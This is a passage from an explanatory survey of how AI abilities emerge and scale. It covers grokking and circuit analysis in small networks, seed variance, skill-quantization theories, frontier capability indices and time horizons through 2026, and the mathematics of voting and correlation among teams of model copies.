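where k is the number of times the numbers from 0 to 112 wrap around the circle. The cosine is 1 when c is correct. With k = 1, the neighbouring answers would score almost as high, so the network adds up five such waves, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the correct answer would score 5 and an answer that was off by one would score about −2.

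To check this, Nanda and colleagues kept only these five frequencies in the network's output, and its loss fell by 70 per cent. When they instead removed the internal signals that carry the frequencies, the network did worse than one that gives every answer the same probability.

They then measured how much copies of the network saved during training relied on the five frequencies. For the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorised answers and did not use the frequencies. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, removing the frequencies harmed performance more and more, which shows that the circular method was taking over. Yet the intact network's loss stayed flat on both training and unseen problems. Its loss on unseen problems dropped only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as it discarded the memorised answers.

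Weight decay, a common training setting that steadily shrinks parameters, appears to drive this process because the circular method works with smaller parameters than memorising does. Nanda's networks did not grok without weight decay or a similar constraint. Power's division model grokked without either, but took about a million steps.

A sudden rise in a score can follow thousands of epochs of gradual progress. But Nanda and colleagues found the five frequencies in the finished network, so nobody could have tracked them during that first run. They also had no way to predict when the score would rise. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, notes that researchers usually build such measures of progress from the finished mechanism, then apply them to copies of the network saved earlier in training.

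A model can learn a rule without the long delay. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in arithmetic. According to the survey, they did this by controlling the size of the parameters at the start of training. In Nanda's experiments, enough data also removed the delay, but the loss still fell sharply partway through training. The sharp drop and the delay therefore have at least partly separate causes.

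### One size, two outcomes

Most scaling graphs show one training run for each model size, but runs of the same model on the same data can differ because a number called the random seed determines the starting parameters and the order of the training examples. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) measured the seed's effect in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained small models on addition with numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds for each model size.

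At many model sizes, the results formed two clusters, one of runs that had learned to handle longer numbers and one of runs that had not. As models grew, the share of successful runs and their performance both rose gradually. The most common result jumped from one cluster to the other once successes outnumbered failures.

A made-up example shows how a single run at each size can mislead. Suppose a failed run scores 5 per cent, a successful run scores 90 per cent, and the chance of success rises steadily with size:

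| Model size | Chance of success | Average score over many runs | Score in one typical run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 9% | 5% |
| 2 | 20% | 22% | 5% |
| 3 | 50% | 48% | 5% or 90% |
| 4 | 80% | 73% | 90% |
| 5 | 95% | 86% | 90% |

A researcher who trains one model at each size has a 72 per cent chance of seeing a single clean jump from 5 to 90 per cent. The jump is equally likely to come just before or just after size 3, so two laboratories could report different thresholds for the same ability. In about 27 per cent of cases, the score would fall back at some larger size, which could make it look as if scaling had harmed the ability.

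Zhao and colleagues still found two clusters when they measured the loss on the worst-predicted token in each answer, which changes continuously, so all-or-nothing scoring does not explain the clusters. This challenges the view that better metrics will make every jump disappear.

They also found evidence of a minimum size. Successful runs first appeared at three layers in one set of experiments, and at two attention heads per layer in another. But if all 200 runs fail at some size, the true chance of success could still be as high as 1.5 per cent. The apparent minimum could therefore be the size at which a very small chance of success becomes large enough to show up in 200 runs.

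Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it using two models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, which have 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, then trained each model further on news articles and MMLU exam questions. When exam questions made up 10 per cent of the training data, the 80 runs of the smaller model split into two groups. One group scored near zero because its answers were not in a valid format, and the other scored at least the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The larger model scored about 25 per cent or better in every run.

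This extends the finding to real language models, but the two groups differed mainly in the format of their answers. The runs also shared most of their starting parameters, so they are weak evidence of how much separately pretrained models would vary.

In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained small models to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" A model could do this by moving the main verb's auxiliary or by moving the first auxiliary in the sentence, and the training questions fitted both rules. The test used sentences such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where only moving the main verb's auxiliary gives correct English. Three-layer models scored around 70 per cent and followed neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100 per cent, but some scored zero because they consistently used the wrong rule.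 A larger model can therefore be more consistent without being more likely to generalise as its developer intended, and a good result from one training run is weak evidence of how the next will turn out.

### Many small jumps under a smooth loss

Sudden changes can also be too small or too specialised to affect the average loss. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a model with 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare-like text one character at a time. They tracked how long its words were, how many were correct and how varied they were. These measures showed a distinct transition early in training, when the model began to produce real words instead of fragments, but the loss curve did not.

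Hong and Hong conclude that such transitions are a general feature of training language models, but one small model trained on one collection of text is weak evidence for a general claim. The transitions may also look sharper than they are because the measures count a word as correct only if every letter is right.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose a general theory of how a smooth loss can hide sudden changes. They suppose that a model's knowledge consists of separate units, or quanta, each of which it has either learned completely or not at all. A unit might be a fact or a simple procedure, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. Models learn the most frequently useful units first, and larger models learn more of them. The theory also assumes that the frequencies follow a power law, so that the k-th most common skill is useful in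 a share of cases proportional to

1/k^(α+1)

where α is a positive constant. If every unlearned skill adds the same loss whenever the text calls for it, a model that has learned the first n skills has a loss above its floor roughly proportional to 1/n^α.

If α = 1, the most common skill accounts for 61 per cent of cases, the second for 15 per cent and the third for 7 per cent. After a model has learned 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 skills, the shares of cases that need an unlearned skill are 39, 24, 13, 7 and 4 per cent. Each doubling of the number of learned skills roughly halves this share, and the ratio gets closer to half as the number grows. With thousands of skills, the loss curve would look smooth even though each skill appeared all at once.

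Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on data they had designed to fit it. They created 500 puzzles and made some much more common than others. In each puzzle, a network had to determine whether three particular digits in a string of zeros and ones contained an odd or even number of ones. Small networks learned each puzzle suddenly, roughly from most to least common, while the average loss fell smoothly. This shows that the mechanism can produce a scaling law, but not that ordinary text works this way.

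On real language, the Pythia models, a public family tested at sizes from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, showed mostly gradual improvement. The loss on some individual tokens dropped at one particular model size, but on most tokens it improved over several sizes. The theory can also explain gradual improvement if many skills contribute to predicting one token, and this makes the theory hard to disprove. The sharp drops could be due to chance, since there was only one training run for each size.

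The researchers also grouped tokens that seemed to rely on the same parts of the smallest model, to see whether group sizes followed the predicted power law. The overall scaling law implied an exponent α + 1 of about 1.08, while the groups gave about 1.24. The researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the results are compatible. But the test is weak, because it can't distinguish an α of 0.08 from one of 0.24, which is three times as large.

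*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory predicts well how loss falls as models grow, but usually underestimates how fast it falls with longer training. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns comes in separate units, and they accept that a smooth process might be simpler. More recent work supports a weaker version of this assumption. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites an analysis by Kangaslahti and colleagues that split a language model's loss by groups of examples and found sudden improvements that the average had hidden.

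If the theory is right, it could help forecast abilities. The number of parameters a skill needs depends on how often the skill helps to predict text. With α at 0.083, the value for the Pythia models, a skill that is useful one-tenth as often would need about eight times as many parameters. A rare skill could therefore appear suddenly and still be predictable. But a forecaster would need to identify the skill in advance and know how often it helps. The theory also currently treats skills as independent of each other.

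### Skills that depend on other skills

Many tasks need several skills at once. If a question needs five independent skills, and each improves from working 50 per cent of the time to 90 per cent, success on the question rises from about 3 to 59 per cent. The same arithmetic applies to long exact answers, but here the rise is steep even if the answer is a single word, so partial credit for tokens would not remove it. This could help explain why Du and colleagues still found thresholds on some exams when they used continuous metrics.

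Not every theory of combined skills predicts a late rise. In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) treat text as requiring combinations of skills and derive what a falling loss implies about those skills. According to the summary in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the theory predicts that competence at combinations improves at the same rate as competence at single skills. Multiplying the success rates of independent skills instead predicts that combinations improve later, so experiments are needed to determine whether they do.

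Liu and colleagues tested this on public models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, using copies saved about every 20 billion training tokens. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running", and 38 tasks that combined simple ones, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". In 54 of 76 cases, models reached the required accuracy on the combined task no earlier than on its parts. In 19 cases they reached it on the combined task before one of the parts, and in three cases before both.

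Combined skills therefore usually come later, but not always. Models were also saved only at intervals, so if a model began passing two tasks between one saved copy and the next, it is impossible to tell whether it did so at the same time or billions of tokens apart. When passing meant reaching a fixed accuracy, models from different families learned the tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean an identical order. The agreement was much weaker when passing meant reaching a set fraction of each model's own best score.

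The structure of the training data could also create a threshold. In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained models on an artificial language and found that scores on narrow tasks suddenly began to improve once the models had learned the language's general structure. They compare this to percolation, the mathematics of how scattered connections join into a large network.

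A simplified version has 1,000 objects and 1,000 properties, and each training example links one object to one property at random. After 500 links there are only small, separate clusters. A large cluster starts to form at about 1,000 links. It contains about 58 per cent of all the objects and properties at 1,500 links, and about 80 per cent at 2,000. If a model could work out unseen pairings only within a large cluster, it would fail on almost all of them until it had seen about 0.1 per cent of the million possible pairings, and would then improve quickly.

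In this example the threshold is close to the square root of the product of the number of objects and the number of properties, so someone who knew both numbers could predict it. Ordinary text doesn't come with a list of objects and properties, and it is unclear how to tell which facts in it are connected in the relevant way, so percolation is still only an analogy for thresholds in large models.

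### Which cases involve a new internal description

Complex-systems researchers would not accept a sudden rise as proof of emergence. McKenzie defines an emergent property by its novelty, meaning that the whole system has it and the separate parts don't, as with the wetness of water, which no single molecule has. McKenzie notes that nobody has shown that jumps or unpredictability are necessary or sufficient for novelty. By McKenzie's definition, almost any skill of a neural network is emergent, since no single parameter can add numbers or translate a sentence.

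The stricter condition set by Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell requires a compact internal description of what the model does, and Nanda's arithmetic network meets it best. Five frequencies and a rule for adding angles explain the network's answers to all 12,769 problems, and it performs better when everything else is removed from its output. This description formed gradually, even though the network's score rose suddenly.

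Induction heads also meet the condition in small models. They find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it, a short rule that covers any pair of tokens. Removing these heads takes away most of the benefit the models get from context. In the largest models Olsson and colleagues studied, the same heads also took part in translation and in sorting words by category, but nobody has shown that a similarly short description covers everything those models learn from context.

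The other experiments don't yet show how a model works internally. Zhao and colleagues found two clusters, which suggest that successful and failed models use different procedures, but they measured the models' results and did not identify circuits. Hong and Hong measured the words a model produced. Michaud's groups of tokens suggest possible skills but don't explain how the model performs them.

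### From tiny models to large ones

Physicists use toy models, deliberately simple systems, to find out what a phenomenon requires. McKenzie distinguishes them from effective theories, which describe a real system accurately at a particular scale. The arithmetic networks are toy models. They show that gradual internal change can produce a sudden rise in a score, and that chance can make a gradual trend look like a threshold, but not how often either happens in a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

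The evidence that a small-model finding carries over to larger models is strongest for induction heads, which Olsson and colleagues saw form at a similar point in training in models ranging from two layers to 13 billion parameters. The order of learning carries over less reliably. Liu and colleagues found that this order had a correlation of 0.93 between models of 7 and 13 billion parameters in the same family, but only 0.64 between the 13-billion-parameter model and a 410-million-parameter model from an older family. Differences in training data may explain part of that gap.

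The thresholds found in small models don't necessarily apply to larger ones. Three layers were enough for Zhao's models to learn to add longer numbers, but only when the sums were written with extra markers and the answer's digits reversed. The 3-billion-parameter model retained some of its performance without induction heads, which suggests that larger models can use several circuits for one task. Removing a circuit may therefore reveal less about them. Nanda and colleagues needed a great deal of manual work to explain a single circuit in a one-layer network.

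Developers can use internal measures like Nanda's to look for early signs of a dangerous ability only if someone already knows the mechanism behind it. Studying smaller models could reveal that mechanism, but only if some of them have the ability. Zhao's results suggest training several small models with different seeds, since one might acquire the ability at a size where most do not. Developers can rarely afford a second run at the largest sizes, and if the only run fails a test, a model trained with another seed might still have passed.

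## Frontier releases from 2024 to 2026: steady trend or jumps

The record for frontier models, the most capable models of their day, differs from that for small models because each developer releases a finished model every few months, trains it only once and publishes little about its size. Scores can still show whether ability has risen steadily or in jumps, if a single scale covers models released years apart.

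### One score from many benchmarks

No single test stays useful long enough to provide such a scale. GPT-2 would score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. Neither test can therefore measure how far o3 is ahead of GPT-2.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 benchmarks into one scale. They assume that each model m has a single capability C and each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α, and that

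score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. If the slope is 1, models one, two and three units more capable should score 73, 88 and 95 per cent. Equal steps in capability therefore raise the score on any one test by less and less as models approach full marks.

The researchers adjusted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the formula matched 1,324 scores from 179 models as closely as possible. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models took tests in common with each of them. The fit determines only relative values, so the researchers set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. They did not include release dates or training compute, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

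On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77, o3 2.51 and GPT-5 2.65. The best available model improved by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Epoch AI, the organisation where several of the researchers work, publishes a rescaled, regularly updated version called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 on it in November 2025.

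With more data, the trend no longer fit a single straight line. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best ECI score grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, and dates the change to April 2024. This roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures. Growth at the faster rate is still linear, though, so forecasters can extrapolate it once a few models have shown the new rate.

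The index has two weaknesses for judging jumps. It reduces each model to one number, even though Claude models do better than the formula predicts on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images. Nobody knows whether a point at the top of the scale represents the same improvement as a point lower down. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has equal units the way the Celsius scale does. An index can rank models fairly well, but a claim that one release was "twice the jump" of another depends partly on the scale's design.

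### Measuring ability in hours of human work

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a unit that is easier to picture, the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced it as the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a human expert needs.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures time horizons. METR hires experienced professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take people two hours, and agents usually finish several times faster than people.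 The chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length. When GPT-5's horizon stood at 2 hours 17 minutes, it always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives estimates from an enlarged set of 228 tasks:

| Model | Time horizon in minutes | 95% confidence interval |
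|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months. On the enlarged task set, it doubled every 131 days from 2023 and every 89 days from 2024. These rates depend on the tasks as well as the models. GPT-5's estimated horizon was 138 minutes on the older set, and rose by 55 per cent when METR changed the tasks and the software that runs them.

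The two measures agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that a model's capability, C, predicts its horizon in minutes as e^(3.69C − 4.58), which gives about three hours for GPT-5. A gain of 0.55 units a year would multiply the horizon by 7.6, doubling it about every four months.

But METR has few tasks long enough to test the newest models. Only 31 of the 228 take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the rest. If a model succeeds on most of the longest tasks, the curve crosses 50 per cent beyond the data, and one or two tasks can move the estimate by many hours. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was already about 12 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities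 are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described the abilities relevant to AI research as getting harder to measure.

### How far Claude Mythos Preview departed from the trend

Mythos Preview is the best-documented candidate for a jump. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026, two months after Opus 4.6, and did not release it to the public. Its skill at hacking alarmed many people, and it also stood out on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index, which includes internal benchmarks.

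Anthropic fitted a straight line to the scores of eight of its earlier frontier models, up to Opus 4.6, and found a rise of about 13.6 points a year. According to the system card (testing report) for Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above that line, equivalent to about five months of progress at the earlier rate. Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, scored 1.0 point above the line, which is within the normal scatter.

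The apparent size of the jump depends heavily on how one measures it. Anthropic also treated it as a change of slope. If the bend comes at Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.9. If it comes at Opus 4.6, growth rises from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.3. The second calculation includes almost no models after the bend except Mythos Preview, so announcing that model a few weeks later would have changed the result considerably.

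There may have been no jump on the public index. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that outside estimates put Mythos Preview on the trend that began in 2024. Anthropic's internal benchmarks might capture real gains that the public ones miss, or its models might be better tuned to the internal ones. The time horizon can't show whether there was a jump, because a normal gain over Opus 4.6 and an exceptional one could both exceed 16 hours. Anthropic also reported that Mythos Preview completed two of three AI research tasks that would take an expert more than 40 hours, but three tasks are too few to determine a time horizon.

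### Later models in 2026

If Mythos Preview had been a lone outlier, later models should have drifted back towards the old line. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese-language news report, gives the figures that Anthropic published in December, including those of three unreleased models:

| Model | Month in 2026 | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | June | 0.250 | 169.9 |
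| Fable 5.1 | August | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Internal model | August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | September | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model | September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model | November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, has a loss of 0.237 and a score of 179.4. From Fable 5 to Opus 5.5, the score rose by 7.5 points in about three months, or roughly 30 points a year. This is about 2.2 times the old slope, if the index kept the same units between April and December. The internal models' scores rose faster, by 10.5 points in three months, although three models over one autumn are a short series.

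METR also found faster growth after its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that scores since October 2025 had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the whole case.

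Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos Preview in April, followed by the old rate of progress. That account no longer fits when the internal models are included, and Mythos Preview looks more like the early part of a faster trend.

The steeper line may also have a less dramatic explanation. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread on the forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed once, in 2024, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. The industry as a whole did not speed up twice. Anthropic may have made its large investment in reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. This fits METR's lower figure for all developers combined, and it would mean that the steeper slope came from a known method and not from a new property of larger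 models.

### What changes between two releases

The 2022 graphs compared models of different sizes that a developer had built in much the same way. Two frontier releases can differ in parameters, training text, reinforcement learning, tools and inference compute at once. A jump in ability from one release to the next could come from any of these, so it doesn't show that ability rises abruptly with scale.

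Pretraining loss makes it possible to separate some of these causes. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that it measures a model before reinforcement learning begins. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's losses in response to Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, where OpenAI's chief scientist had done the same. The 机器之心 report sets OpenAI's losses, measured on text from the company's own code, beside Anthropic's capability scores for the same models:

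| Model | Pretraining loss on OpenAI's code | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, the capability score rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. At Anthropic's old rate of 13.6 points a year, that gain would take more than a year and a half. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5.

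Anthropic's August 2026 internal model and Fable 5.2 also have almost the same loss, but Fable 5.2 scored 3.6 points higher. Du and colleagues found that models with the same loss got nearly the same test scores, but they tested models straight after pretraining. Later training breaks that link, so a threshold in pretraining loss no longer predicts when a finished model will acquire an ability.

Pretraining loss and capability scores are also only loosely linked over time. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's losses and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Capability scores did not speed up by nearly as much. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports a suspicion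 that the acceleration is a measurement artefact, and notes that the set of test text is small and that OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the acceleration. Losses from OpenAI and Anthropic are not comparable, because the companies measure them on different text.

A model's score also depends on how much inference compute it uses. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) describes models that keep improving when they use far more compute on a task than they ever used on one during training. Testing such a model only at a low compute budget will underestimate it. Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one, so the small gap between Fable 5.2 (179.4) and GPT-6.2 Astra (176.4) may partly reflect the different settings.

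### Training compute and algorithmic progress

Kaplan's article also reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. That threshold is about 40 times the compute used to train Google's largest PaLM model from 2022. Kaplan concludes that the recent growth in capabilities has come mainly from algorithmic progress, meaning methods that get more from each operation. Total training compute has therefore become a poor guide to what a model can do.

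Compute still matters a great deal. Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it to run experiments, produce training data and do reinforcement learning. The statement about 10²⁶ covers only "most" models, and Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the Mythos and Fable models could be exceptions. If so, a larger training run might explain part of the April jump, but Anthropic has attributed that jump to human research without giving details.

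Anthropic's figures give some idea of how much size contributes within one generation. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 went through the later stages of training in the same batch, but Fable 5.2 has a larger pretrained model and scored 2.0 points higher. Fable 5.1 had scored 4.7 points higher than Fable 5 after two months of improvements, with almost the same loss. In this case, those improvements raised the score more than the increase in size did, but one comparison between sizes can't establish a rule, particularly when the sizes are secret.

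The number of training operations at which an ability emerges falls as methods improve. Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 3 × 10²⁴ in two years, close to what PaLM used. Smaller and smaller training runs would produce the ability, with no change in how sharply it appears when a developer scales up a fixed design.

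One also cannot cleanly separate progress due to algorithms from progress due to scale. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that some new methods help only in large training runs. In Davidson's invented example, a design saves a tenth of the compute or less at 10²⁰ operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A test for sharp thresholds today would therefore need models of a range of sizes, all trained with the same current methods.

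### Predicting the total and predicting the parts

Aggregate scores have been fairly easy to extrapolate. METR found that an exponential curve fitted its time horizons from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises without limit as it approaches a fixed date. Mythos Preview was only about five months ahead of Anthropic's trend line. But the forecasts fail when the slope changes. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI progress in 2026 to speed up by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3, but METR's estimate for Anthropic was close to 2.

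Predicting a particular ability is harder. If a model suddenly becomes very good at one skill, such as finding security flaws, a score built from dozens of benchmarks will rise only slightly, and it won't change at all if no benchmark covers that skill. Testers can partly check for such jumps by using Ho and colleagues' formula to compare a model's result on each benchmark with the result its overall capability predicts, but this works only for abilities that somebody already tests.

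OpenAI's losses illustrate the gap between predicting loss and predicting abilities. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) summarises Pachocki's account, in which GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. The loss curve could have been used to estimate when a model would reach 0.76, at least once the curve had steepened. But the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, replied that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki argues for tracking loss partly because developers can treat a fall as a warning that a model may have gained abilities for which no test yet exists.

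## What mathematics says a group of agents can add

The benefit of adding copies of a model depends mostly on what the copies do. They can vote on an answer, search for one that a verifier will accept, or divide up the work. Simple formulas cover these cases, but all of them rest on assumptions that often fail for copies of one model.

### Voting

The French mathematician Condorcet worked out in 1785 how often a majority would be right. Suppose an odd number of voters, n, choose between two answers. Each is right with probability p, and they vote independently. The majority is then right with probability

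P = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n. Eleven voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time are right together about 75 per cent of the time, and 101 such voters about 98 per cent. If p is above one half, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. Even voters who are right only 51 per cent of the time reach about 98 per cent when there are 10,000 of them. Below one half, voting makes things worse. Eleven voters who are each right 40 per cent of the time have a majority that is right only 25 per cent of the time.

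When a question has many possible answers, the most common answer can be right even if most agents are wrong. If 30 per cent of agents get a sum right and the other 70 per cent are split among dozens of wrong answers, the right answer still gets the most votes.

The result is known as the Condorcet jury theorem, and its weak point is the assumption that agents err independently. Suppose an agent is right 90 per cent of the time on easy questions and 30 per cent of the time on hard ones. On a test with equal numbers of both, it averages 60 per cent, as before. If eleven copies vote, the majority will get nearly all the easy questions right but only about 8 per cent of the hard ones, or 54 per cent overall. The group does worse than one agent because the copies tend to fail on the same questions.

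### Correlation and effective team size

Statisticians describe this overlap with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 when one agent's errors reveal nothing about another's and 1 when all the agents are right or wrong together. A formula that the statistician Leslie Kish published in 1965 for surveys of similar people converts a correlated group into an equivalent number of independent members:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

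The effective team size, N_eff, is the number of independent answers whose average would be as reliable as the average of N correlated answers.

| Agents | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 10 | 2.0 |

As the group grows, its effective size approaches 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.1, the first ten agents supply as much evidence as 5.3 independent ones, and the next 9,990 together add less than that. Increasing the group from 10,000 agents to 100,000 would add almost nothing, but cutting the correlation among the original 10,000 to 0.01 would raise their effective size about tenfold.

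The formula assumes that every pair of agents is equally correlated and that the group pools its answers by averaging or voting. It doesn't apply to agents that work on different parts of a task.

### The Ringelmann law

A century ago the French engineer Maximilien Ringelmann found that people pulling together each contribute less as their group grows. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, looked for a similar pattern in language models. They let the correlation change with team size, as ρ = cN^(−β), and put this into Kish's formula. The share of a team that counts as independent is then

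R(N) = N_eff/N = 1 / (1 + c(N − 1)N^(−β))

If β is 0, the correlation never falls and the effective size can't exceed 1/c. If β is between 0 and 1, the effective size keeps growing, but ever more slowly, roughly as N^β/c. If β is 1 or more, the effective size grows in proportion to the number of agents. With c at 0.5, for example, 10,000 agents have an effective size of 2 when β is 0, 20 when β is 0.25, and about 6,700 when β is 1.

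To find out which regime real teams fall into, Bertalanič and Fortuna gave teams of up to 30 agents three tests. Two were multiple-choice, with 724 hard questions from MMLU and 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA. The third, GSM-Hard, had 1,017 mathematical word problems with free-form numerical answers. Each agent answered alone and then revised its answer twice. Before each revision, it read the other agents' answers in the debate condition, only its own earlier answer in the self-correction condition, and similarly long answers to unrelated questions in the placebo condition.

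The formula closely fitted all 44 combinations of model, test and condition. Bertalanič and Fortuna estimated c and β from teams of two, three and five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, their main model. With those estimates, the formula predicted the results of teams of 7 to 30 with an average error of 5.5 per cent, while an ordinary power law was off by 32 per cent. For two other model families, a constant correlation predicted almost as well, so the extra parameter β often adds little.

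Debating teams had a β close to 0 on every test, and so had a firm ceiling:

| Test | Ceiling for copies of Qwen2.5-7B | Ceiling for a mix of three model families |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU questions | 1.2 effective agents | 1.9 |
| GSM-Hard | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| GPQA | 1.2 | 1.8 |

On the MMLU questions, debate contributed little to the agreement, because copies of the model already agreed almost completely before it began. On GSM-Hard, agreement started at about 0.51 and rose to 0.78 after the agents read each other's answers. Thirty debating agents then counted as about 1.8 agents, while thirty that saw only their own answers, or irrelevant ones, counted as about 6.

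Bertalanič and Fortuna also modelled how discussion makes agents agree. If an agent reads k colleagues' answers in each of τ rounds, the correlation becomes approximately

ρ = 1 − (1 − ρ₀)(1 − α)^(kτ)

where ρ₀ is the correlation before discussion and α is the chance that an agent in the minority switches after reading one answer from the majority. With ρ₀ at 0.5 and α at 0.05, reading four colleagues in three rounds raises the correlation to 0.73, and so does reading two colleagues in six rounds. In teams that already largely agreed, arrangements with the same kτ did end up within about 0.04 of each other. The match was looser when there was only one round.

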